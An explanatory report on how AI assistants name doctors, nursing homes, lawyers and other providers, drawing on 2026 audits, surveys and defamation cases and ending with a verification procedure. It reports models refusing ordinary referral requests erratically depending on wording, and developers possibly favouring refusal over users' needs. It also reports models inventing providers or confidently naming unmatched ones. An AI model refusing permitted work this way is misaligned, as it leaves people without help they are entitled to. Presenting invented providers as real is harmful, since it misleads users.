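# How AI assistants should recommend specific named professionals and businesses

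## What happens when a user asks an assistant for a name

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which doctor to see, which solicitor should handle a house purchase, or which firm to trust with their savings. The assistant often replies with a *referral*, an answer that names one or more specific providers for the user to consider. A *provider* is any professional or business an assistant may name, such as a surgeon, a nursing home or a restaurant. Researchers have only recently begun to compare referrals with official records, and most of the evidence dates from 2026.

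### From the question to a short list

Suppose a user types, "Which primary care doctor in Denver should I see?" The assistant may decline to name anyone. If it names someone, the name can come from what the model learned in training or from web pages and databases it looks up for this question. The developer's settings, the user or the model determines which of these happens, depending on the product.

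A model that answers from memory generates a Denver doctor's name as it does any other text, from patterns in its training data, without consulting a list of doctors. The name may be right if many pages discussed that doctor, but the model can still produce a plausible name when few did. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models questions much like the Denver one about the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and found complete entries for invented doctors, with a title, a middle initial and a street address.

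When an assistant answers with search, the model writes a query, reads the results, often searches again, and composes its answer from the pages it has found. Ibrahim and Zaki ran their questions through OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra with search on August 21, 2026, and each answer took five to seven searches and included roughly three to five citations. With search, 64% of the doctors the model named matched a clinician in the right city, compared with 11% when it answered the same questions from memory. Search also raised the cost of about 2,000 questions from $20 to $163, or from roughly one cent an answer to eight, which gives a developer with millions of users some reason to limit searches.

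The candidates are then whoever appears on the pages the assistant finds, and the sources of those pages vary by field. For doctors, they were mostly health systems' marketing pages and appointment-booking sites, and only 0.3% of citations pointed to a government source. For nursing homes, 36% did, mostly to Care Compare, where Medicare publishes its ratings.

Next, the model drops nearly all of the candidates, the step outsiders can observe least. A large city has many primary care doctors, and the answer has room for perhaps three. Citations help only somewhat, because Ibrahim and Zaki caution that they are the system's own account of its sources and may not be the evidence behind each name. The reasons given for recommending a doctor may also have played no part in the choice.

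Finally, the model writes the list. The prose is equally fluent whatever the source of the names, so a user cannot tell from the style whether a name is based on an official record, independent reporting, customer reviews, the provider's own marketing or the model's memory alone. These kinds of evidence are the *source classes* of a referral.

### How many people ask

Independent pollsters have mostly measured how people use chatbots for information in general, rather than for recommendations of professionals or businesses. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so a person can get an AI referral without opening a chatbot.

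Health is the best-studied area. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, June 2026) found that 34% of 3,488 US adults used chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% used them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The health-policy organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used chatbots for health in the past year. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) gives a lower figure, one in four, from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. None of these surveys reports how many people used a chatbot to choose a doctor, but KFF's suggests that some users badly need a name. Some 18% of its health users, and 38% of those under 30, said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

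The closest figure comes from Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, a survey of 8,000 US adults in December 2025. It found that 32% had used a chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier. Almost a third of those, or about one in ten adults overall, had used one to search for providers. Rock Health has an interest in the result because it invests in digital-health companies, but its overall figure for health use agrees with Pew's and KFF's.

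Marketing firms report much higher numbers. TechTarget (2026) cites a survey by the vendor rater8 in which 47% of patients had used AI to look for a provider, up from 31% at the end of 2025. People aged 45 to 60 were more than twice as likely to have done so as people under 30. Pew, KFF and Rock Health all found the opposite age pattern for health use, which is a reason to doubt the total. BrightLocal sells services to businesses that want customers to find them. Its *Nearly Half of Consumers are Asking AI for Business Recommendations* covers local businesses of every kind and reports a rise from 6% to 45% in one year among about 1,000 US consumers.

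There is less evidence on money and law. *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (Morga, 2026) reports a Gallup survey with the investment firm Edward Jones, in which about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year turned to AI. Using AI to find an adviser seems rarer. ThinkAdvisor's *Half of $5M Investors Found Their Advisor Without a Referral* (2026) reports that nearly 9% of respondents found one that way. In the UK, JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey from December 2025 and January 2026 of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 16.3% of whom had used a chatbot for help with it. The chatbot users drew on more sources than the others did (3.7 on average against 1.9), but a smaller share had sought a solicitor's advice (34% against 45%).

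On these figures, choosing a professional through an assistant was still a minority habit in early 2026, though a fast-growing one.

### How the answer differs from a results page and from a human referral

A page of search results typically shows ten links, with more on later pages, while an assistant's answer often contains, in Ibrahim and Zaki's words, "three names and nothing below them." A provider who would have come fourth is therefore missing from the answer, whereas one ranked eleventh by a search engine can still be found, though with difficulty. A results page also keeps its sources separate, so the reader can see that one link leads to a hospital's advertising and another to a regulator, and can notice when they disagree. An assistant merges its sources into a single answer, which makes these differences harder to see.

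How much this matters depends on whether people look any further, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a small survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that only 12 of 63 people who got health information from chatbots cross-checked it. That was a lower rate than for search engines, although people also followed the chatbots' advice less often. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported a more reassuring result in *AI Consumer Research* (April 2026). Among people who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, compared the advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% followed the AI's suggestion.

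But current accounts are easier to compare than lawyers, and many people barely compared lawyers before assistants existed. According to Legal Futures' *More consumers than ever choosing unbundled services*, 44% of legal consumers shop around, which was a record high. *Consumer understanding and use of Digital Comparison Tools*, from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, found that just over a quarter of respondents looked at only one provider in detail before choosing. When someone like that gets a short list from an assistant, they may consider only the top name.

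The main difference between a referral from a person and one from an AI assistant is accountability. A family doctor who recommends a cardiologist usually knows the patient, may hear how the visit went, and answers to a licensing board. Certified financial planners owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the client's interest. AI cannot fulfill that duty, according to the summary of Morga's article on the website of the body that certifies the planners. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* notes that in England and Wales, a regulated solicitor comes with professional oversight and a complaints process, while a person using an AI legal tool directly may have neither. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress after acting on a general-purpose AI tool's investment advice,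 and among people who already used AI for personal finance, 41% believed in at least one protection that does not exist. These findings are about advice rather than referrals, but users are probably no better protected when an assistant recommends a bad professional than when it gives bad advice.

The other difference is scale. A doctor who habitually recommends the same cardiologist affects their own patients, but other doctors have other favorites, so their errors and preferences partly cancel out. An assistant can repeat one preference to everyone who asks, and ChatGPT alone was used by 44% of US adults in February 2026. Two measures of this effect are *exposure*, how often a provider is named across many users' answers, and *concentration*, how much of that exposure goes to a few providers. Scale also helps with corrections, because a developer who finds a fault can fix it for every user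 at once, which no one can do in a human referral network.

### Who stands to gain or lose

The user has the most obvious stake. In *UK justice charity warns against taking AI's advice on law firms*, So (2026) reports that Edward Romain, founder of the charity Blind Justice UK, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the top conveyancing solicitors in Doncaster. A firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had penalized came first on all three lists. For Maidenhead, Claude suggested a firm that the SRA had forced to close seven months earlier. One person's questions about three towns can't show how often this happens, but such a recommendation could harm a buyer who is about to send a deposit to a solicitor.

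When an assistant names a provider, that provider gains customers, and an equally good one nearby loses them without learning why. Providers' interests therefore differ from the user's. If ten Denver doctors are equally suitable, a patient loses nothing when the assistant names any three, but the other seven may lose a lot of business if it names the same three every time.

Assistants also describe real people wrongly, sometimes by giving an invented referral a real person's name. Ibrahim and Zaki could not match some of the doctors that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory to anyone in the right city, and 46% of those doctors shared a name with a clinician somewhere else. That clinician may get calls from strangers, or may be linked to a specialty, an address or even a disciplinary history that belongs to someone else. Ibrahim and Zaki released no table linking individual providers to misconduct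 records, because such a pairing could damage a reputation if taken out of context.

### What registries, credentials, reviews and directories establish

A *registry* is an official list of licensed or registered providers, sometimes with quality scores or disciplinary records. Ibrahim and Zaki used federal data on four kinds of American provider, and the records vary widely in what they contain.

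| Registry | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare clinician file | Practice locations and specialties, in 3.4 million rows; a companion file scores 541,334 clinicians | Most clinicians' quality; the scores cover a selected group and experts dispute their worth |
| Medicare hospital file | An overall rating of one to five stars for hospitals, among 5,419 facilities | How good a particular department or surgeon is |
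| Medicare nursing-home file | Star ratings, persistent poor performance and recent abuse citations, for 14,693 homes | Assisted-living facilities, which fall outside it |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adviser roster | Criminal, regulatory and civil disclosures for 17,155 firms | How grave an event was, since very different events share one category |

A match in the Medicare clinician file is useful evidence that a doctor exists and practices in a given city, but it doesn't verify the doctor's license, because state medical boards handle licensing and discipline. A missing entry doesn't prove that a provider is fictitious, since renamed and suburban practices are easy to miss. The absence of a disciplinary record also calls for caution. According to So, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) stops publishing its regulatory decisions after three years, so a clean page may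 only show that nothing recent has happened.

A *credential* is a license, registration, specialty certification or similar status that an outside body grants and can withdraw. It shows that the holder met a minimum standard and still holds the status, but it does not rank holders against each other. In the Blind Justice UK tests, the chatbots' references to the regulator centered on the "SRA-regulated" badge that review sites display as a mark of standing. The SRA can fine a firm because it regulates that firm, so a fined firm can still carry the badge.

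Review scores average the opinions of customers who chose to post. Customers are good judges of a meal or a long wait but much poorer judges of a diagnosis or the drafting of a will. The number of reviews is a separate measure that mainly reflects how visible a business is. Ibrahim and Zaki compared ratings and review counts for restaurants in August and September 2026. In a random sample drawn from municipal inspection lists, the average rating was 4.42 stars and the median restaurant had 357 reviews. The restaurants that the models recommended had from 2.9 times as many reviews (with search) to 5.3 times as many (an open-weight model answering from memory), but their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher.

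Directories are the weakest source of evidence about a provider. Providers may write their own entries or pay for them, and the entries may not have been checked. Some directories also look more official than they are. Among the pages cited for nursing homes, Ibrahim and Zaki found commercial sites that repackage Care Compare's data. The copied data can fall out of date, and the owners' commercial interests may influence how they present it.

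An assistant that names providers must meet four requirements. It must report credentials that are true and current. It should spread attention fairly among equally qualified providers, so that a small early lead in visibility does not decide who gets the work. It should not let businesses get onto the list by paying the developer or by rewriting web pages to influence the model. And it should tell the user what nobody has checked. These requirements can conflict. For instance, a longer list spreads attention more widely, but it also takes more time and money to verify.

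## Deciding whether to give names at all

An assistant that cannot check a provider can still help, so it has more options than naming one or refusing. *Abstention* means declining to name a provider, whether or not the assistant suggests another way to find one.

### The possible responses

| Response | When it suits the request | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Name providers | The assistant can search, and official records exist to check the names against | A mistake sends the user to a bad or invented provider |
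| Compare the user's own candidates | The user already has names from a doctor, a friend or an insurer | It does nothing for someone who has no candidates |
| Explain how to choose | The user has time, and the choice depends on personal preferences | The user still has to find someone |
| Point to a registry or referral service | The assistant cannot search, or cannot check the names it finds | Registries are often long lists with no guide to who is suitable |
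| Decline outright | The request has a harmful purpose, such as finding a doctor who sells prescriptions | A legitimate user gets nothing |

High stakes are a reason to check names more carefully, but not necessarily a reason to withhold them. The choice of a surgeon matters more than the choice of a plumber, both because a bad one does more damage and because a good one helps more, and the patient has to choose one whatever the assistant does. Urgency is also a reason both to give names and to check them, since someone who needs a lawyer tomorrow has no time to study a guide to choosing lawyers or to discover that a phone number is wrong.

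How much search helps depends on the field. The large gain that Ibrahim and Zaki found for doctors almost disappeared for hospitals. When gpt-5.6-terra named hospitals from memory in August 2026, 48% matched the federal record, compared with 53% when it used search. Local records matter because the assistant can check web pages against them, but most countries lack registries as detailed as the American ones.

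### The case for declining

The best reason to decline to give names is that the model may invent them. *Fabrication* means naming a provider who does not exist or does not practice in the stated location. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), without search. It named nursing homes 9,081 times, and only five of those names matched Medicare's file for the right city. They argue that the honest course for a model answering from memory in fields like this is to refuse to give names.

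That argument is convincing for individual doctors and for nursing homes, but much weaker for hospitals.

Declining also protects people whom an answer might describe wrongly. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes how Microsoft's Bing, using ChatGPT, confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The technologist sued for $25 million in 2023, and the court sent the dispute to arbitration. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) calls this kind of error entity conflation. The answer attaches true facts about one person to another, which could also happen with two surgeons who share a name.

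### The legal risk

A false AI-generated statement can hurt a business. In late 2024, customers began canceling contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), they had read in the AI-generated summary at the top of Google's results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued the company, but Wolf River's executives could not get the summary fixed with Google's correction tools.

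Wolf River sued for defamation in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that none of the numerous sources Google cited contained the claim. It also describes a customer who gave up a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

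Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had missed the deadline for doing so and returned the case to Minnesota's state courts. The ruling did not address whether Google is liable, and no court appears to have decided that since.

A defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. The standard of fault depends on who is suing. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) explains that a public figure must prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private plaintiff can often win by proving negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Most plumbers, family doctors and small law firms would probably count as private plaintiffs,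 so the people an assistant is most likely to recommend may also have the least to prove if they sue.

OpenAI won an early case of this kind, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Haynes Boone explains that the court relied on ChatGPT's repeated warnings about errors, the lack of evidence that OpenAI was at fault, and Walters's admission that he had suffered no harm. The journalist, the only person to receive the statement, had not believed it. Wolf River's customers apparently believed what they read and left because of it, so a general warning about errors may protect Google less.

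In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss a suit against Google by the activist Robert Starbuck, and in September a federal judge in Illinois let part of another suit against the company proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Both plaintiffs allege that Google's AI kept producing falsehoods about them after they had complained, but neither has proved it. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explores why Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, does not cover text that an AI generates.

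*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that a German court found Google's summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Search engines usually have some protection because they send readers to pages that other people control (ASIS International, 2026). By October, according to Forrester, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

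In referrals, most of the defamation risk comes from negative claims. An assistant is unlikely to defame a firm by recommending it, even if the firm turns out to be poor, but it may well defame a competitor by wrongly telling the user that the competitor is under investigation. These cases do not address whether a user could sue over a bad recommendation.

A developer worried about defamation can therefore do a lot without banning names. It can allow negative claims only when an official record supports them for that exact provider, and it can let providers report errors and then correct them. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that AI search products will instead become cautious and simply stop naming businesses that could be confused with others. That would prevent some mix-ups, but a small firm with a common name would lose customers through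 no fault of its own.

### The case against declining

A refusal does little harm to someone who can ask a sister who is a nurse or a colleague who just bought a house. It does much more harm to a newcomer, or to someone like the KFF respondents who turned to chatbots because they had no regular provider. Fabrication hurts many of the same people. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that models' recall is worse for small cities than for large ones, and that residents of smaller cities have fewer other ways to find a provider. If a developer has its assistant refuse to give names, these people are spared invented ones but still have no doctor. Turning on search for these questions would help them more, despite the extra cost.

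Users who get no name will look elsewhere, and what they find may be no better. There seems to be little research on what people do after a refusal, but Ibrahim and Zaki's restaurant data allow one comparison. The restaurants that Google Maps returned for generic searches had 4.8 times as many reviews as the typical restaurant. The gap was much smaller for the restaurants gpt-5.6-terra picked with search, though Google's had slightly higher ratings. On this evidence, a diner who turned to Google instead would see even more prominent places that are about as good. The comparison may not hold for doctors or lawyers.

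OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, also gives some support to naming. It treats inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an execution error, meaning that the model understood the task but did it badly. The remedies it lists include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It discusses refusal under the separate heading of harmful instructions, which doesn't fit a request for a good dentist. But OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Because developers are blamed for bad referrals but hardly at all for unhelpful refusals, they may have their models decline more often than is good for users.

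### How erratic refusals are

In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, refusals depended heavily on the wording of the question. The open-weight model, answering from memory, never refused when the researchers asked it to list a few well-regarded options by name. When they asked which provider it would pick for a family member or trust most, it refused 64–84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. A worried son or daughter is quite likely to ask in this way. Refusals would be easier to defend if they came when the names were least reliable.

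The model's overall refusal rates were somewhat more sensible, because it refused more often in the fields where it invented the most names. It refused no requests for restaurants, 14% for hospitals, 31% for doctors and advisory firms, and 40% for nursing homes. But in every field it answered all requests that used one of three phrasings asking for a list, and only about 5% of the doctors it named in those answers matched the registry.

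Small changes to the instructions had a similar effect. In a preliminary test on doctor questions, the model refused 22 of 108 times. When the researchers added a demand for individual doctors rather than practices, it refused 61 to 68 times. They think the model treated the demand as a request for a personal referral, which its safety training had taught it to decline. The researchers also tried asking for nearly the same information as a numbered list with each doctor's full name and practice. Refusals did not rise sharply, and the share of answers naming an individual doctor rose from 45% to 63%.

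These figures are of little use for judging how helpful the refusals were. Ibrahim and Zaki counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I can't recommend" as a refusal, even if it went on to explain how to use Medicare's website.

The proprietary model, gpt-5.6-terra, rarely refused, and its weakness was closer to overconfidence. Answering from memory, it named nursing homes for 90% of the questions about them, but only a third of those names matched the registry. It named doctors less often from memory, 67% of the time, but did so 93% of the time with search.

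Refusals were also common in a much larger experiment. *Prompt Engineering Experiment on ChatGPT's Ability to Recommend Orthopedic Surgeons* (Haupt and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Medical Informatics*) put 40,500 queries to ChatGPT about surgeons in four cities. According to Ibrahim and Zaki's summary, ChatGPT refused just over half of the queries, and fewer than half of the recommendations that the researchers coded were valid surgeons. Frequent refusals therefore did not make the remaining answers trustworthy. The study did not compare answers with and without search, so it is unclear how many of the refusals or errors search would have prevented.

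### A decision procedure

A better policy would depend on what the assistant can verify, so that rewording a request does not change whether it gives names. The assistant could work through five questions in order.

1. Has the user already supplied names? If so, check and compare those, and add others only if the user wants them.
2. Can the assistant search? If not, it should name only large, well-known institutions, and say that it has not checked them. For individuals and small firms, it should direct the user to a registry or referral service.
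3. Does an official record cover this field and place? If so, name only providers who match it. If not, reviews and independent reporting may be enough when a mistake is cheap to fix. When it is not, a referral service is safer.
4. How much harm could a bad choice do? The greater the harm, the more the assistant should check before naming anyone, and the higher the developer should set the probability of being right that a name has to reach.
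5. How soon does the user need someone? Urgency is a reason to give more names, with phone numbers and a fallback. It does not justify skipping the check that the provider exists and has a license.

Suppose first that someone in Denver asks for a plumber to fix a leaking pipe. If water is coming through the ceiling, the answer should start with how to shut off the supply. A bad plumber can be expensive, but the user can usually call another one, so the assistant needs only moderate evidence to name one. If it can search, it should name about three plumbers whose licenses it has confirmed and mention their reviews. Some US states leave plumber licensing to cities, so it may have to check a local register. If it can't search, it should name nobody, because a model has probably retained even less information about a small plumbing business than about a doctor. It can still explain how to look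 up a license and what to ask about the price before work starts.

A request for a cancer surgeon calls for far more checking, and the patient usually has at least a few days to choose. The assistant should first ask what kind of cancer the patient has, how far they can travel and which surgeons their oncologist or insurer has suggested. If the patient already has two names, comparing them is probably more useful than adding a third. Otherwise, the assistant can start with hospitals, using the US National Cancer Institute's list of designated cancer centers, and then look for surgeons there who treat that cancer. Before naming a surgeon it found on a web page, it should confirm the surgeon's specialty, location and license, and say that none of these shows how well the surgeon operates. If it can't search the web, it can name a major cancer center but shouldn't name a surgeon.

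The hardest of the three requests comes from a user who needs an immigration lawyer tomorrow. Refusing outright would be the worst answer, because a missed hearing can lead to deportation, the user may know nobody to ask, and unlicensed people sell immigration help to people in this position. With search, the assistant should give perhaps five lawyers whose licenses it has confirmed, with phone numbers, and tell the user to start calling at once because it cannot know who is available. A lawyer licensed in one US state can represent clients in immigration court in another, so a lawyer missing from the local bar's list may still be licensed. The assistant should also link to the Justice Department's list of free legal services for people in immigration court. Without search, it should give only that list and the state bar's referral line, because the user could lose their only day trying to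 reach a lawyer the assistant invented.

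## Checking that a provider exists and is licensed

An assistant following the procedure above names only providers it can match to an official record. How much this helps depends on how often unchecked names are wrong and on what a match proves. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from Ibrahim and Zaki.

### How the audit worked

Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 audit covered 100 metropolitan areas, from New York, with 19.9 million people, to places of about 600,000. In each one, the researchers asked for a primary care doctor, a hospital, a nursing home and a financial advisory firm, and in 13 they also asked for a restaurant.

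Two models answered these questions. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b answered from memory on August 19 and 20, 2026. It received nine wordings of each question, three times each, or 10,854 prompts in all. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra answered 2,010 prompts on August 21, once with search off and once with search on. Only the search setting changed between those two runs, so the difference in their results measures the effect of search. Comparisons with gpt-oss-120b are less direct, because the model and the prompts both differ.

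A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, then extracted the recommended names from each answer. On 150 hand-labeled answers, it found 98% of the names, and 98% of the names it listed were correct. Finally, the researchers looked up each name in the federal registry for its field. The *match rate* is the share of recommended names that appear in that registry for the place the user asked about.

A match required the name, city and state to agree. A name that fitted several entries did not count, which excluded very large firms such as Morgan Stanley. Ibrahim and Zaki added the state after an early version confused places such as Miami, Oklahoma, with other cities of the same name. They accepted partial names only for hospitals, so that "UCLA Medical Center" could match "Ronald Reagan UCLA Medical Center."

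### How many names matched

| Field | gpt-oss-120b, from memory | gpt-5.6-terra, from memory | gpt-5.6-terra, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 4% | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 0.06% | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 44% in the largest metros, 25% in the smallest | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 23% (for the smaller gpt-oss-20b) | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Search helped a great deal with doctors and nursing homes but little with hospitals and advisory firms. Ibrahim and Zaki think this is because hospitals and large firms appear on many web pages, so a model retains their names from training, whereas an individual doctor may appear on only a handful. They did not measure web coverage, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Restaurants, which the web covers heavily, fit it fairly well. Google Maps listed 96% of the different restaurants that gpt-5.6-terra named from memory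 and 99.5% of those it named with search.

The table's low match rate for hospitals when gpt-5.6-terra can search is more likely due to naming differences than to invented hospitals. People call a hospital by its brand, while the registry may list it under a longer or older name. Hospitals are much easier to find online than doctors, yet their match rate with search is lower. Without the allowance for partial names, the hospital rate falls from 52.5% to 35.8%.

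### When a match is a coincidence

A match can also be wrong because of a *name collision*, where a made-up name happens to belong to a real provider. If a model invents a Dr. Michael Johnson in Houston, a file with 3.4 million rows may well contain a real Michael Johnson there.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested whether the doctors a model named matched registry entries only by chance. Every doctor question asked for primary care, so if the model had real information about the doctors it named, most of the matched ones should practice primary care. Chance matches should resemble a random draw from the registry, in which 13.5% of clinicians have a primary care specialty. Among the open-weight model's matched doctors, the share was 11.4%, statistically indistinguishable from a random draw. The model's 4% match rate therefore reflects luck, and it made practically no genuine doctor referrals.

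Gpt-5.6-terra passed the test. From memory, 79.9% of its matched doctors were in primary care, and with search 97.9% were. Multiplying the primary-care shares by the match rates shows that about 0.5% of all doctors recommended by the open-weight model were in both the right city and the right specialty, compared with 9% for gpt-5.6-terra from memory and 63% with search.

Finding a doctor's name in a national list proves even less, because it mostly shows that the name is a common one. About 80% of the doctors' names that the open-weight model produced belonged to someone in the national file, but so did 69% of the names the researchers made by shuffling the first and last names at random.

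### Real providers who don't match

Match rates also err in the other direction, understating how many of the names are real. The matching rule required the provider's city to be the main city of the metropolitan area, so suburban practices counted as unmatched. Renamed practices did too. Some of the unmatched nursing homes were real assisted-living brands, and a doctor who sees no Medicare patients may be missing from the clinician file.

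Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the effect of suburbs by matching names across the whole metropolitan area. The match rate for doctors rose from 10.8% to 12.9% from memory and from 63.9% to 67.8% with search. For nursing homes, it rose to 39.2% from memory and 75.5% with search. These gains are modest, so suburbs explain only a small part of the failures.

The names that still fail to match are harder to interpret. The researchers inspected samples of 100 unmatched names. Among the sampled doctors that gpt-5.6-terra had named with search, 56% appeared nowhere in the national file. This implies that about a fifth of all the doctors it named with search were absent from the file, compared with nearly half of those it named from memory. Some of the missing doctors are probably real people who go by a nickname or do not take Medicare, so a fifth is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share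 of names found with search that were wholly invented. That figure excludes real doctors whom the model placed in the wrong city.

The rule an audit uses to decide whether a name is real can affect its results more than any other factor. Ibrahim and Zaki point to research in which the choice of rule changed measured error rates by a factor of ten. Anyone comparing two audits should check which rule each one used before comparing the percentages.

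### What the rates mean for a list of three doctors

Users usually get a list, and they may call a name on it that doesn't match. If each name on a list of three has the same chance of matching, independently of the others, the chance that all three match is 0.639³, or about 26%, with search. From memory, it is 0.108³, or about 0.1%.

The chance that at least one of the three names matches is much higher, about 95% with search and 29% from memory. So if the assistant has searched, a user willing to make several calls will usually reach a real doctor. But for all three names to match 90% of the time, each would have to match about 96.5% of the time, far above any of the audit's registry match rates.

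The 26% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. All three names may come from the same page, so they may all be right or all be wrong depending on how good the page is. Errors that cluster this way would make both completely correct and completely wrong lists more common than independence implies. The true figure also depends on how many unmatched doctors are real. If we use the metro-wide rate instead, the chance of three matches with search rises to 31%.

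By the same arithmetic, a remedy would take little work. An assistant that searches for candidates, looks up each one and drops those that fail needs about five to end up with three matches. If it named candidates from memory, it would need about 28, and some of the matches would be coincidences.

### Large and small cities

Ibrahim and Zaki divided the 100 metros into thirds by population to measure how much worse models' recall is in smaller cities. When gpt-5.6-terra answered from memory, its match rate for doctors was 16.3% in the largest third and 9.5% in the smallest. The rate fell from 53.4% to 36.6% for advisory firms and from 52.5% to 42.6% for hospitals. The largest drop was 19 points, for the open-weight model's hospital matches.

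With search, the gaps for doctors, nursing homes and advisory firms disappeared, and only hospitals still had a mild decline, from 56.6% to 48.9%. Search therefore helps people in smaller cities most, at least for doctors and advisory firms.

Repeated questions about one city are not independent observations, so the researchers ran a stricter analysis of these gaps that treated each metro as a unit. Gpt-5.6-terra's gap for advisory firms held up, as did the open-weight model's gaps for doctors and hospitals, but gpt-5.6-terra's gaps for doctors and hospitals became too uncertain to rule out chance. The smallest metro in the study had around 600,000 people, so the results don't show how an assistant performs in a rural county with few doctors.

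### Results from other models

Consumer chatbots did much better in a test by Gupta, Bhagwat and colleagues (2026), *Identification of Board-Certified Plastic Surgeons Using Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2026, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Perplexity Sonar for five board-certified plastic surgeons in each US state. They looked up all 1,000 names by hand, and every one belonged to a real provider. The American Board of Plastic Surgery had certified 92.5% of them, with rates from 90.0% for Perplexity to 98.0% for Gemini.

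Newer models may be part of the explanation, but the task was also easier. A state has more prominent surgeons than a city, plastic surgeons advertise heavily, and the prompt named the credential. People who look up names by hand also accept small variations that a strict matching rule would reject. Gupta and colleagues did not report checking licenses or locations, or whether each chatbot searched the web for each answer, though they note Gemini's link to Google search. Even so, their result shows that chatbots in 2026 do not inevitably invent names on a large scale. At the average error rate, if the errors were independent, about a third of five-name lists would still include at least one surgeon without the requested certification.

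In most of that study's errors, the doctor was real but worked in a neighboring field, and a smaller test found the same pattern. Gazan, Emrich and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek which doctor to see for back pain running down a leg, an injured shoulder and numb fingers at night. They asked about Lynchburg, Virginia, and Trumbull, Connecticut, because they knew the local doctors there. They presented the results in *Can Artificial Intelligence Direct Patients Towards a Complaint-Specific Provider?* at the 2026 meeting of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS).

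| Chatbot | Appropriate doctors | Correct phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 17 | 6 of 9 |
| Gemini | 9 of 21 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek | 4 of 10 | 2 of 15 |

Of the 18 inappropriate names, 13 were real local providers in the wrong specialty, and DeepSeek invented the other five. The samples are too small to rank the chatbots with confidence. A model that was right only 84% of the time would still score 17 out of 17 about once in 20 attempts. Gazan and colleagues also do not state the model versions or whether search was on. Perhaps the most useful result is that only 13 of the 30 phone numbers were correct. Most of the wrong ones led to local medical offices outside orthopedics.

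Two older studies of eye doctors are now mainly of historical interest. In one, *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google Bard on April 11, 2023, for four ophthalmologists in each of 20 large US cities. Most of the names were wrong, including 73.8% of ChatGPT's and 67.5% of Bing's. The study gives Bard's error rate as 62.5% in one place and 97.5% in another.

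Less than three weeks later, Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*, asked the same three chatbots about eyelid surgeons in the same cities and rejected 133 of the 672 suggestions. Of these, 87 were in the wrong city, 34 did not exist, and the rest included doctors who had lost their licenses and three surgeons who had died. Bing sent users to the wrong place in 36 of its 80 answers in the first study and one of 173 in the second, so even in 2023 a single test was a poor guide to a chatbot's reliability.

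### The check, step by step

These studies show that a doctor the assistant names may not exist, may have lost a license, may practice another specialty, may work elsewhere or may have stopped working. No single lookup will catch all of these errors, so the assistant should make five checks before it names anyone in a licensed field.

1. Fix the identity. The assistant should use the name and place to find the provider's official number, and then use that number for every later lookup. An American doctor has a state license number and a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number used in billing. A British doctor has a General Medical Council (GMC) number, and a UK financial firm has a firm reference number. If two people fit the name and place, the assistant needs another detail, such as a middle name or the practice's address, before going on.

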